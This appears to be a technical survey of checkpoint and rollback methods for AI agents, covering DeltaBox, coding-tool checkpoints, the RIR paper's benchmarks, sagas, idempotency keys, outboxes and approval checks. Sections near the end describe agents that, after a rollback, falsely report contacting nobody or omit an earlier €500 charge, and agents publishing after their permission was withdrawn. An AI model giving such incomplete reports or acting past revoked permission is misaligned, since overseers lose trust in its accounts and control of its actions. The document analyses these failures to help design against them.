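DeltaBox stores files in layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. When the agent edits a file, the new version goes into the top layer and the old version stays below. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to an earlier set of layers, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds however far back the checkpoint is.

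To save running programs, DeltaBox uses fork, an operating system call that clones a process. The clone shares the original's memory, and the system copies a piece of memory only when either process changes it. DeltaBox freezes the clone and keeps it as the checkpoint. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the frozen clone and lets the new copy run. It also writes a CRIU image in the background, in case it has to delete the clone to free memory. After a restore, the agent's process gets its next command only when both the files and the memory are ready.

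DeltaBox takes 10.8 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and it does this while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. Restoring a checkpoint takes 1.9 milliseconds on average. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for tree search, in which a program tries several continuations from the same state, and for training runs that start many agents from one state. They measured its speed but did not test whether it helps agents recover from more mistakes. The AgentRewind results suggest that a harness using DeltaBox for recovery would have to add a note about the failed attempt, because the restored process has no trace of the rollback. DeltaBox also leaves out files outside the task's repository and cannot undo a write to a remote database.

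### Checkpoints in current coding tools

In most coding tools, the user decides when to restore a checkpoint, whereas AgentRewind lets the agent decide. The makers' documentation shows how much the tools differ, including Anthropic's page on Claude Code, Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, Cline's *Checkpoints*, Google's *Checkpointing* (for Gemini CLI), and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

| Tool | When it saves | What the user can restore | Limits |
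|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files, conversation or both | No changes by shell commands; few subagent edits; no linked files |
| Kiro | At each user prompt | Files and conversation together | No changes by shell commands or connected outside tools |
| Cline | After every tool use, including commands | Files, conversation or both | Can be slow and use much storage on very large projects |
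| Gemini CLI | Before a tool modifies files | Files and conversation together | Off unless the user enables it |
| Replit | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Files and conversation, plus the development database if selected | Does not restore the production database |

The most important gap is shell commands, which agents use to move and delete files, install packages and run scripts. Kiro, like Claude Code, cannot undo the changes these commands make. Cline can undo changes to the project's files because it records the whole project after each command. These records take up storage, and some makers think the benefit doesn't justify it. Nous Research turned checkpoints off by default in its Hermes Agent because, as its *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains, most users never roll back and the saved data keeps growing.

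How often a tool saves matters as much as what it saves. Claude Code, Kiro and GitHub's Copilot CLI create a checkpoint for each user prompt, which suits a user who sends a prompt every few minutes. But if an agent works for hours on a single prompt, the only checkpoint is at the start of that run. Going back to it discards all of the agent's work, as in the restarts that failed on the Astropy task.

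These tools also don't add a note about the failed attempt. When a user restores a Kiro checkpoint, for example, Kiro discards the later conversation, so the user has to explain what went wrong in the next prompt. Claude Code and Cline let users restore only the conversation, which resembles the version of AgentRewind that did worst. This is reasonable when a user wants to keep the current files and try a different prompt, but the user should tell the agent that the files have changed.

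A restore can also destroy work or be impossible. If a user edits a file by hand after Kiro has saved it, restoring the checkpoint deletes those edits. Replit lets users undo a rollback by moving forward again, as long as they haven't made new changes. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the last save. According to Tabnine, its command-line agent needs Git to create snapshots and "will silently fail" without it, so a user may discover only after a mistake that there is nothing to restore. Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is deliberate, because the changes happen on a remote machine.

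None of these buttons would have saved the shop, because its agent was working on a live customer database. Replit's comes closest, but it rolls back only the development database, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. Cursor tells its users that checkpoints "are not version control", and they don't replace database backups either.

Developers who build their own agents can automate some of this with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on the software behind Claude Code. Their program can store each checkpoint's identifier and later rewind the files to any checkpoint.

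### How often to save and how much to keep

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a rollback, but each one takes time. Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, μ the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the running time. A failure happens on average halfway through an interval, so it costs about T/2 of repeated work, or a share T/(2μ) of the running time. The total loss is

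C/T + T/(2μ).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2Cμ).

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits Young with the formula and Daly with a later refinement that includes recovery time. Both are approximations that hold when saving takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

Suppose a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and a failure occurs every 900 seconds on average. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 2 × 900) = 60 seconds. Saving then takes 3.3% of the time and repeated work another 3.3%, for a total loss of 6.7%. Saving every 20 seconds raises the loss to 11.1%, and saving every five minutes raises it to 17.3%.

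Faster checkpoints make shorter intervals between them worthwhile. With the same failure rate, E2B's checkpoint time of 1.07 seconds would give an interval of 44 seconds, and DeltaBox's 10.8 milliseconds would give 4.4 seconds. A single agent step can easily take longer than 4.4 seconds, so a harness with snapshots that fast might as well save at every step, especially if it saves while the agent is waiting for the model anyway.

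The formula assumes that the system detects a failure at once, as it would a crash. Agents often detect their mistakes late, and by then the latest checkpoints may already contain the damage. Supercomputers have a similar problem when corrupted data goes unnoticed until a program uses it. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues showed in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) that late detection leaves the best interval between checkpoints essentially unchanged, because the delay adds the same amount of lost time to each error however often the system saves.

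What late detection does change is how many checkpoints the system has to keep. If it keeps the last k checkpoints, and the detection delay follows an exponential distribution with mean μ_d, the chance that an error is older than all of them is at most

e^(−(k−1)T/μ_d).

In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically came about nine steps after the decisive error. If a step takes 20 seconds, that is a delay of 180 seconds. If the system saves a checkpoint every 60 seconds, the chance that no checkpoint from before the error remains could be as high as 72% when it keeps two checkpoints, 26% when it keeps five and 5% when it keeps ten.

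Some agents would need a longer history than that. Wang and colleagues measured the delay between the fault and the visible failure in 88 question-answering runs. The fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. In many of these runs, a harness that kept only the last few checkpoints would have had none from before the fault.

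When there are many checkpoints, it also becomes harder to tell which ones are free of errors. Aupy and colleagues suggest checking the state immediately before saving it, so that at least one recent checkpoint is known to be good. Replit's agent similarly creates checkpoints after testing its changes. But a state can pass its tests and still contain errors. The shop's checks would pass with the wrong default values in the table, and the harness would save them as a good state.

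## When to go back, how far, and what to remember

A harness with many checkpoints still has to decide whether to use one, which one to restore, and what the agent should remember afterwards. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate decisions. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), leaves the agent's model unchanged and adds model calls to review the run, choose a checkpoint and write down lessons. The same model handles every call, with different instructions, so any gain comes from the procedure rather than a stronger helper model.

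### When to go back

An agent that goes back too early abandons a path that might have worked, and one that goes back too late has more to undo. RIR reviews a run when the agent asks for a rollback, or when a certain number of steps has passed since the last review. The reviewing model sees the task, the agent's steps and some counts, such as how many actions had no effect. It decides whether to continue or roll back. If it decides to continue, it also gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next scheduled review:

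L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min).

By default, L_min is 4 and L_max is 8. An urgency of 0.75 gives 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 steps.

Scheduled reviews help when an agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. In one run, an agent trying to read an old Excel file tried several tools that were not installed and repeated a command, but never asked for a rollback. A scheduled review ended the attempt. On the next attempt, the agent extracted the text with a basic shell command and answered correctly. The researchers concede that an agent that changed its approach without a rollback might also have succeeded, because the failed commands had not damaged anything.

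The agent can only request a rollback. Its rollback tool has one field, for the reason, and the agent cannot name a checkpoint or a number of steps. The request uses one step but changes nothing in the environment. If the reviewer refuses, the agent gets an explanation and carries on. Yu and colleagues chose this design so that the agent does not immediately lose good work over a moment of doubt.

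A stuck agent may also be wrong about why it is stuck. In one simulated science task, an agent tried to move a battery that it had left in another room. The simulator returned "No known action matches that input", so the agent blamed its wording and asked for a rollback. The reviewer refused, but granted a later request after the agent had moved the wrong object. That rollback put the agent back in the room with the battery, where the command to pick it up, which had failed before, worked.

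AgentRewind, by contrast, lets the agent choose the checkpoint. Yu and colleagues did not test a version of RIR that gives the agent this choice, so it is unclear how much the restriction helps.

### How far to go back

RIR chooses a checkpoint in two stages. The model first picks out the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure, from checkpoint l to checkpoint u. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that range at which the cause is absent:

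r* = max{ i ∈ [l, u] : Escape(σ(Cᵢ), f) = 1 }.

Here σ(Cᵢ) is a short summary of checkpoint i, and f is the reviewer's diagnosis. Escape equals 1 if restoring the checkpoint would remove the cause. A checkpoint later than the chosen one would keep the cause, while an earlier one would discard good work. In practice a language model makes these judgments, so the choice depends on the diagnosis being right.

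In a simulated household, an agent had to put a bottle of soap on the toilet. It found a spray bottle in the third cabinet and put that on the toilet instead. RIR restored the checkpoint just before the agent opened the cabinet. This was one step earlier than the rule requires, so the agent had to open the cabinet again. It then searched the countertop, found the soap and completed the task.

An agent that checks its work more often doesn't have to go back as far. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that checks the screen after every action and retries only that step if something looks wrong. This raised its success rate from 48.46% to 54.11% and roughly halved its speed. The check caught 43.58% of the wrong actions, and 75.12% of the actions it flagged were in fact wrong. It had to use the real result of an action. When it was given only the old screen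 with the intended action marked on it, the gain fell to 0.7 points. A wrong action that passes the check stays in the run because the agent never goes back more than one step.

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebRollback, which lets a web agent's model decide when to go back and return to any earlier page in one move. The paper compares it with best-first search, which always continues from the page with the highest score. A page on the right path may look unpromising until the agent is close to its goal, so best-first search often left good paths. On the WebVoyager benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, WebRollback solved 44.30% of the tasks and switched pages 3.2 times per task. Best-first search solved 39.82% with 5.3 switches, and an agent with neither method solved 38.06%. WebRollback goes back by reloading a page's address,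 which does not cancel an order the agent has placed.

### What to remember

Restoring the context removes what the agent learned on the abandoned path. AgentRewind makes up for this with a free-form note, while RIR keeps a four-part memory outside the checkpoints.

| Part of the memory | What it contains | What happens at a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Task objective | What the agent has to achieve | Stays the same |
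| Environment model | Facts about the environment, such as what a cabinet held | Stays, and grows with each review |
| Attempt history | What earlier attempts achieved, and how | Grows |
| Failure analysis | Why the latest attempt failed | The model writes a new one |

An agent keeps its lessons after a rollback, but it should not keep claims about the state it abandoned. After the rollback in the soap task, the agent's memory could still include what the cabinets held, but not that a spray bottle was on the toilet, because that was no longer true. The agent gets its current position and possessions only from the restored checkpoint.

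The instructions for writing the memory are strict, because "the next attempt obeys your words verbatim". The model has to state the conditions under which each action failed. For example, it should write "Picking up the battery failed while the agent was in the bedroom" rather than "the battery cannot be picked up", which would stop the agent from trying again elsewhere. The model also may not claim that something doesn't exist just because a search failed to find it.

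Models don't always follow these instructions. In one household task, an agent had to clean a cloth, but it picked up a hand towel first and could hold only one object. When it tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the memory then recorded several times that the cloth was "not interactable". The fourth rollback finally restored a state in which the agent's hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again, and the memory still discouraged it from trying the cloth. Six of the nine rollbacks in this run went to the same checkpoint. The model was supposed to prefer checkpoints it had restored less often, but it compared the counts incorrectly, once calling 1 lower than 0.

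A lesson can also be plausible but useless. In one task, an agent had to make red paper, and the recipe was to mix paper and red paint. The agent read the recipe 13 times and rolled back 14 times but never tried the command "mix". The advice stored in its memory was repeatedly to find the correct name or method for handling the paper, so it tried 39 variations of looking at the paper or picking it up.

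Yu and colleagues chose these two runs because they contained repeated rollbacks, and gave the agents extra steps. The runs show how RIR can fail, but not how often it does.

### What the containment theorem proves

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about recovery methods. Suppose one method can return to any checkpoint, and another has the same memory options but can go back only certain distances. For example, it might always restart from the beginning or always go back three steps. Let Π_RIR be the set of all possible policies for the first method, and Π_j the set for the second. Any policy for the restricted method is also available to the unrestricted one, which can simply ignore its extra options. Therefore Π_j ⊆ Π_RIR, and

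V*(Π_RIR) ≥ V*(Π_j),

where V* is the highest success rate that any policy in the set could reach.

The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about RIR's actual performance, because it compares the best possible policies. RIR's policy comes from a language model following the review instructions, and the model can use the extra options badly. Yu and colleagues call the result "a capacity statement rather than a performance guarantee".

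For example, in one experiment with the model Qwen3.8-27B, a version of RIR that could choose any checkpoint, but did so in one stage instead of two, did worse than a version with fewer options, which kept the lessons but never rolled back. The first solved 71.96% of the ScienceWorld tasks, and the second solved 75.64%.

The theorem also doesn't cover most of the rival methods in the experiments, because they store different information after a failure.

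### Results on three benchmarks

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require web searches, code and files (GAIA). They compared it with an agent that had no recovery method and with several earlier methods. One of these, Reflexion, restarts a failed task with a written lesson from the first attempt. Another, GA-Rollback, uses a second model to check the agent's actions and trigger rollbacks. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

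| Model and benchmark | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 67.16% | 74.63% | 77.61% | 81.30% |
| Qwen3-14B, ScienceWorld | 31.37% | 35.38% | 26.94% | 36.67% |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 19.08% | 21.71% | 18.42% | 23.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ALFWorld | 85.82% | 77.61% | 62.69% | 94.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ScienceWorld | 67.89% | 62.36% | 53.51% | 76.75% |
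| DeepSeek-V3, GAIA | 34.87% | 34.21% | 26.97% | 37.50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 96.27% | 97.01% | 89.55% | 99.25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceWorld | 70.11% | 70.85% | 72.32% | 79.70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GAIA | 49.34% | 52.63% | 48.03% | 50.66% |

RIR did best in eight of the nine comparisons. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it beat the agent with no recovery method by 7.8 points with Qwen3-14B, 6.6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.6 with Qwen3.8-27B. The gain was smallest with the strongest model partly because that model already solved nearly every task in ALFWorld.

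Reflexion won on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B. Yu and colleagues suggest that the limit of 24 steps left RIR little time to use what it had learned after a rollback. Reflexion may also have had more steps, because it makes up to two attempts. According to a note on the efficiency results, the limit applied to each attempt separately, but elsewhere the paper describes a shared budget. The gap is only 2 points and the researchers give no margins of error, so it could also be due to chance.

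The researchers changed or removed parts of RIR one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows the results on the 271 ScienceWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V3. The last three columns are averages per task.

| Version | Tasks solved | Steps | Rollbacks | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RIR | 76.75% | 42.4 | 0.92 | 9.85 |
| Lessons but no rollback | 70.48% | 36.5 | None | 8.12 |
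| Rollback but no lessons for the agent | 69.37% | 46.7 | 1.30 | 11.82 |
| Reviews only when the agent asks | 73.43% | 44.2 | 0.86 | 6.28 |
| Reviews on request and at fixed intervals | 69.00% | 46.6 | 1.17 | 11.32 |

The agent with no recovery method solved 67.89% of these tasks. Lessons alone and rollback alone each added less than 3 percentage points, but together they added almost 9. Without lessons, agents needed more rollbacks and more steps, which suggests that they repeated some of their mistakes. In the AgentRewind experiments, rollback without a note also did poorly.

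### The cost of badly timed rollbacks

The timing of a check can matter a lot. In *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GA-Rollback's checking model interfered too early in household tasks. An agent has to look in several places before it can find anything, and the checker could mistake this searching for an error. Making the checker wait until the agent had taken six steps raised success on ALFWorld from 80.6% to 88.1%. Longer waits helped less, because the checker then had to analyse a longer run with more errors in it.

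GA-Rollback usually helped in its developers' own tests with small models. With Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, it raised success on a shopping benchmark from 34.0% to 41.2%. But it used about five to six times as much text and time as a plain agent.

GA-Rollback did much worse in Yu and colleagues' comparison. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved an average of 47.72% of the tasks on the three benchmarks, while the agent with no recovery method solved 62.86%. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task and RIR about once. Every unnecessary rollback discards good work and uses up steps, and a capable agent probably has more good work to lose.

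The number of rollbacks can't be the whole explanation. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback went back 0.22 times per task, compared with 0.66 for RIR, but still scored 23 points below the agent with no recovery method. It may have gone back at the wrong moments or to the wrong steps. Li and colleagues had reported that it had trouble choosing the right step on ALFWorld. Its settings may also have been unsuitable, since Yu and colleagues used the published ones, which its developers had chosen for smaller models.

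RIR's results also show that more intervention isn't always better. Reviewing at fixed intervals as well as on request led to more reviews, rollbacks and extra model calls than the full version, which sets the interval by urgency. But with fixed intervals, DeepSeek-V3's success rate was 7.75 points lower and Qwen3.8-27B's was 3.32 points lower, while Qwen3-14B's was slightly higher. Setting the interval by urgency therefore seems to help stronger models, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

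Most of RIR's extra calls come from reviews, not rollbacks. With DeepSeek-V3, the full version averaged 7.08 reviews and 0.92 rollbacks per ScienceWorld task. Each rollback took three more calls: two to choose the checkpoint and one to write the lessons. Reviews and rollbacks together account for nearly all of the 9.85 extra calls. To save money, a developer could run reviews only when the agent asks for them, which cut the extra calls by about a third and kept more than half of the gain.

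### Continuing, going back or starting again

Rollback is useful when an earlier action has left the environment in a state that blocks the task. In many other cases, the agent should continue from where it is. Under RIR's instructions, the reviewer first checks whether a failed action lacked some precondition. An agent in the wrong room, for example, can walk to the right one. The reviewer should also let the agent continue while it is still learning something new, or if its only problem is a belief that the memory already contradicts, since a rollback would not remove that belief.

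*HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that install software. HerAgent divides an installation into blocks, such as installing a programming language or a project's libraries, and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its checks. When a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it from the previous checkpoint. It goes back further only if the evidence points to an earlier block or if its repairs keep failing.

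In one HerAgent example, an agent installed the wrong version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, at step 7. The installation succeeded, and the error appeared only at step 14, when the website failed its check. Going back one step would have kept the wrong version, while a restart would have discarded several correct installations. HerAgent goes back to just before the block that installed Node.

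A rollback can also be technically possible but leave the work inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times and then sends calendar invitations. If the assistant later finds that the calendars it used were outdated, it could undo and repeat the first step, but the invitations would still show the old time. DART therefore blocks a rollback if finished work depends on the step being undone, or if the rollback would cross an action that the developers have marked as irreversible. If it finds no safe checkpoint, it reruns the whole task.

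In a check of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers found no wrong decisions. However, developers have to define the parts of a task and their dependencies in advance. DART also doesn't look for mistakes that produce no visible failure.

Starting over makes sense if the mistake came near the beginning, if no clean checkpoint exists, or if repeating the work takes little effort and has no outside effects. For long tasks, it is usually a poor default. With Qwen3.8-27B, a version of RIR that always returned to the start solved 71.59% of the ScienceWorld tasks in an average of 49.1 steps. A version that kept the lessons but never rolled back solved 75.64% in 31.7 steps, and full RIR solved 79.70% in 39.2 steps.

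A fresh start can also serve as a final check. Once every block works, HerAgent repeats the whole installation in a clean environment. This catches installations that worked only because of something left over from an earlier repair.

### What an agent can no longer report

If a rollback removes a failed attempt from the context, the agent may also leave that attempt out of its report. None of the papers tested this, so how far it applies to RIR is an inference from how RIR's memory works.

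RIR's memory would preserve only part of what happened. Its attempt history lists what each attempt achieved, and the model is instructed to leave out attempts that achieved nothing. Each new failure analysis replaces the previous one and keeps only the points that are still valid. Suppose an agent posts a message in a company chat during its first attempt and then goes through two rollbacks. RIR cannot delete the message, but the agent's context may no longer mention it. The agent could then falsely report that it contacted nobody, and nothing in its context would contradict the report. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that overly aggressive rollback could conceal errors in high-stakes settings.

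One way to avoid this is to keep the old context after a rollback. The system in *Planarian* (2026) keeps all of it and adds a notice that the rollback happened. The agent can still see what it did, unless the harness later shortens the context for other reasons. But in the AgentRewind experiments, agents that kept their old context after a rollback solved far fewer tasks than those whose context was also rolled back.

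A log outside the agent's context avoids that trade-off. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes such a log for systems that release new software. The system writes an entry only after attempting a rollback, so the entry can record whether the rollback worked. If the rollback failed, the entry includes a warning for the operator that the log and the live system may not match. An agent's harness could log abandoned steps in the same way and show them to the agent before it writes its report.

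## Actions that rollback cannot undo

A checkpoint covers only what the harness controls, so rolling back to it doesn't undo sent emails, payments or deletions on other companies' servers. An agent can use a log to see that it took these actions before the rollback, but Wang and colleagues point out that agent frameworks often don't record which external effects have already happened.

Restoring the context can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat an action it no longer has a record of, such as sending the shop's marketing email. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent and simulated outside services. In all 10 runs that went back to a checkpoint before an irreversible action, the agent carried out the action twice. This happened in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated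 or leftover effects in all of them. None guaranteed that a call to an outside service would take effect exactly once. Attackers can also exploit restored agents.

### The output commit problem

Distributed-systems researchers studied actions that rollback cannot undo long before there were AI agents. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. The simplest solution to this "output commit problem" is to save the state before sending the output, but this delays every output.

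Some systems avoid taking a full checkpoint before each output by logging every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message. After a crash, they replay the events in order to reach the same state. This works only if the program always reacts to the same events in the same way, which a language model may not do. According to Zheng and colleagues, rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even at temperature 0. A harness can replay the model's recorded answers instead, but an agent that goes back to try something different needs new answers.

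The classic rule of saving state before sending output protects a good state from a crash, but a harness often rolls an agent back because its state was wrong. If the agent saves a wrong state and then sends an email based on it, the state can be recovered, but the email is still wrong. An agent's state is therefore safe to act on only if it has been both saved and checked.

### Sagas and compensation

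Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, started from a problem with long database jobs. A job that books several flights may take hours, and if the database locks everything the job touches, other customers have to wait. The authors split such a job into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which becomes final at once. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ (the last one may not need it). The system guarantees that it will run either the whole job,

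T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or, if the job stops after step j, the completed steps followed by their compensations in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Compensating for a step means undoing that step's effect rather than restoring the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 reserved seats. A job books one more, making 41, and then another customer books one, making 42. To undo the job's booking, the compensation must subtract one, leaving 41. Writing back the old value of 40 would erase the other customer's booking.

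In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that simple undo methods can erase changes other people made after the agent acted. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit. Merging the versions worked if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not if they overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

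Other people can also act on a step before the system compensates for it. If a reservation takes the last seat on a flight, another customer may book elsewhere, and cancelling the reservation later won't bring that customer back. Some actions can't be compensated for at all, and Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of launching a missile. Letters and cheques are easier to compensate for, because the sender of a letter can write again to explain and a bank can stop a cheque.

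Compensation can also fail. If its code has a bug, the system can neither finish the job nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest running a second version of the code that works differently, or having a programmer repair the first by hand. If every remaining step will succeed after enough retries, the system can instead finish the job without compensation. Retrying is suitable when a crash interrupts a sound plan, but not when the agent's plan was wrong.

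Designers disagree about whether permission to take an action should include permission to reverse it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes permission for a compensating action if the conditions for the original action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate permission. Requiring separate permission slows recovery, but it seems safer for payments, since a refund also moves money and an agent can be wrong about whether one is due.

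### Idempotency keys and outboxes

An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request count only once. If a payment service receives two requests with the same key, it carries out the first and returns the same result for the second. This helps when a confirmation gets lost and the sender repeats the request because it can't tell whether the payment went through.

With agents, the key has to survive the rollback. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that transfers $500 using a reference number it has made up. After a restore, it makes up a new number, the bank sees a new transfer, and the recipient gets $1,000. The harness should therefore create the key and store it outside the state that rolls back. Wang and colleagues cite results from a benchmark called LIMBO, in which frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of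 episodes. Attaching a key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. (The 28% presumably comes from a different mix of episodes.)

Some services don't accept keys, so the harness has to find out what happened before it tries again. When an outcome is unknown, Agent libOS blocks automatic retries until there is enough evidence to determine it.

An outbox holds effects back. In its database form, a program saves an outgoing message in the same transaction as the change it reports, and a separate program sends it later. If the transaction fails, the message is neither saved nor sent. If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it sends the message again, so the receiver still needs a key to recognize the duplicate. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that even together, outboxes and keys do not guarantee that effects in several services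 each happen exactly once.

An agent's outbox can hold messages until a person or a check approves them. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds external effects until the agent's whole task has passed validation.

### A double payment, and how to avoid it

In another invented example, an agent at an events company has to book a meeting room for a client, charge the client's card and confirm by email. The room costs €500, but the client's contract, which the agent has not read, includes a 10% discount.

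1. The agent books the room, and the harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent charges the card €500.
3. The agent emails the client to confirm the booking and the price.
4. The agent reads the contract, finds that the price should have been €450, and asks for a rollback.
5. The harness restores the checkpoint and adds a note that a 10% discount applies.

The note records what the agent learned but omits the €500 it already charged. The restored context shows that the agent has booked the room and charged nothing, so it charges €450 and sends another confirmation. The payment service treats the charge as a new payment. The client has now paid €950, but the agent's work report mentions only the €450.

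Now suppose the harness keeps a log of released effects outside the checkpoint and gives each effect a key. After the rollback, the agent again tries to charge €450. The harness finds the earlier charge for the same booking in the log, blocks the new one and shows the agent the entry. The agent refunds €50 instead. The confirmation of the refund gets lost, so the harness resends the request with the same key, and the service returns the first result without paying a second refund. The log also contains the email, so the agent sends a correction.

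| | Naive restoration | Log, keys and refund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollback | €500 charged | €500 charged |
| After the rollback | €450 charged | €50 refunded |
| Client has paid | €950 | €450 |
| Emails | Two confirmations with different prices | One confirmation and one correction |

A key without the log would not have been enough. If both charges had used the same key, the service would not have taken a second payment, but the client would still have paid €50 too much. The log also has to record why the agent took each action. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, the harness can find every effect that needs compensation.

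The company can refund the client because it received the money. If the agent had paid a supplier by bank transfer, getting the money back might have depended on the supplier. Even in the better run, the client briefly paid too much and received a wrong email. An outbox could have held the email until the agent had checked the price.

### What current systems assume

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines compensation with an outbox. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix lets it reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, because Atomix can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In one test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

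The results for recovery in general are less clear. The researchers made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time during customer-service tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind. It completed 16 by replaying from checkpoints, and at most two with most other methods. The main advantage of Atomix is therefore control over what the agent sends out. This control depends on developers labelling every tool correctly and on every call passing through Atomix. An agent that needs a reply to its email also can't get one while the email is in the queue.

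*Planarian* adds compensation to an agent's database access. A program between the agent and the database adds two commands to each change, one to save the affected rows beforehand and one to record which rows the change touched. The change and both commands run as a single transaction, so the database cannot keep the change without the information needed to reverse it. On a rollback, Planarian reverses the changes from newest to oldest and restores the local files and programs to the same point. On 50 database tasks, saving and rolling back added about 3% to the running time.

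Planarian refuses in advance any request it cannot reverse, so it would block the email to the client. The prototype covers only SQL, the usual language for database commands, and the design assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. In a live shop, customers change the data too, so restoring a saved row can erase a customer's later change.

Zheng and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, ACRFence, a system that would keep a log like the one in the worked example. When a restored agent called an outside service, a small language model would compare the call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the purpose differed, for example because there was a new recipient, ACRFence would block the call until the agent explicitly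 started a new branch. The comparison could be wrong, for example if the model took a second genuine payment of the same amount to the same person for a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* describes a related system, Crab, that also gives restored agents stored responses.

A restored context can also contain an approval that its owner has since withdrawn. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking approvals at the moment an effect becomes permanent. The approval service issues a single-use permit that expires and covers one exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same operation. For example, a permit for one €500 charge would not allow a second charge of €450.

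Santos-Grueiro tested the method, CommitGate, with coding agents whose permission to publish had been withdrawn without notice. All 12 unauthorised publications went through without the check, and none did with it. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agent published to a test environment for which it had separate permission. The check took less than a millisecond on average. It assumes that the approval services are honest, that the rules list every relevant fact and that no protected action can bypass it. It also can't stop a mistake that somebody has properly approved, such as the first €500 charge.

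### Sorting actions before they run

All of these methods require knowing in advance which actions the agent can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses the same three classes as Sah and colleagues (reversible, compensatable and irreversible) and adds a fourth for actions that change nothing. Depending on an action's class, a harness can let the agent act freely, stage the action in an outbox, or ask a person first.

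| Treatment | Suitable actions | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Reading, and changes with a cheap and reliable undo | Editing a file after saving a copy | Time to save the copy |
| Stage | Actions that can wait until the agent has checked its other work | Confirming a booking by email | A later effect and no immediate reply |
| Ask | Actions that could do serious harm and have no good undo | Emailing 1,200 customers | A person's time and the wait |

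Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for actions such as disclosing information to outsiders. They consider an undo exact only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A harness can move some actions to a milder class by saving the earlier state first, but an action keeps its stricter class if the harness cannot confirm the save. Dropping the shop's `opt_out` column could have qualified for a milder class this way, but sending the marketing email could not have.

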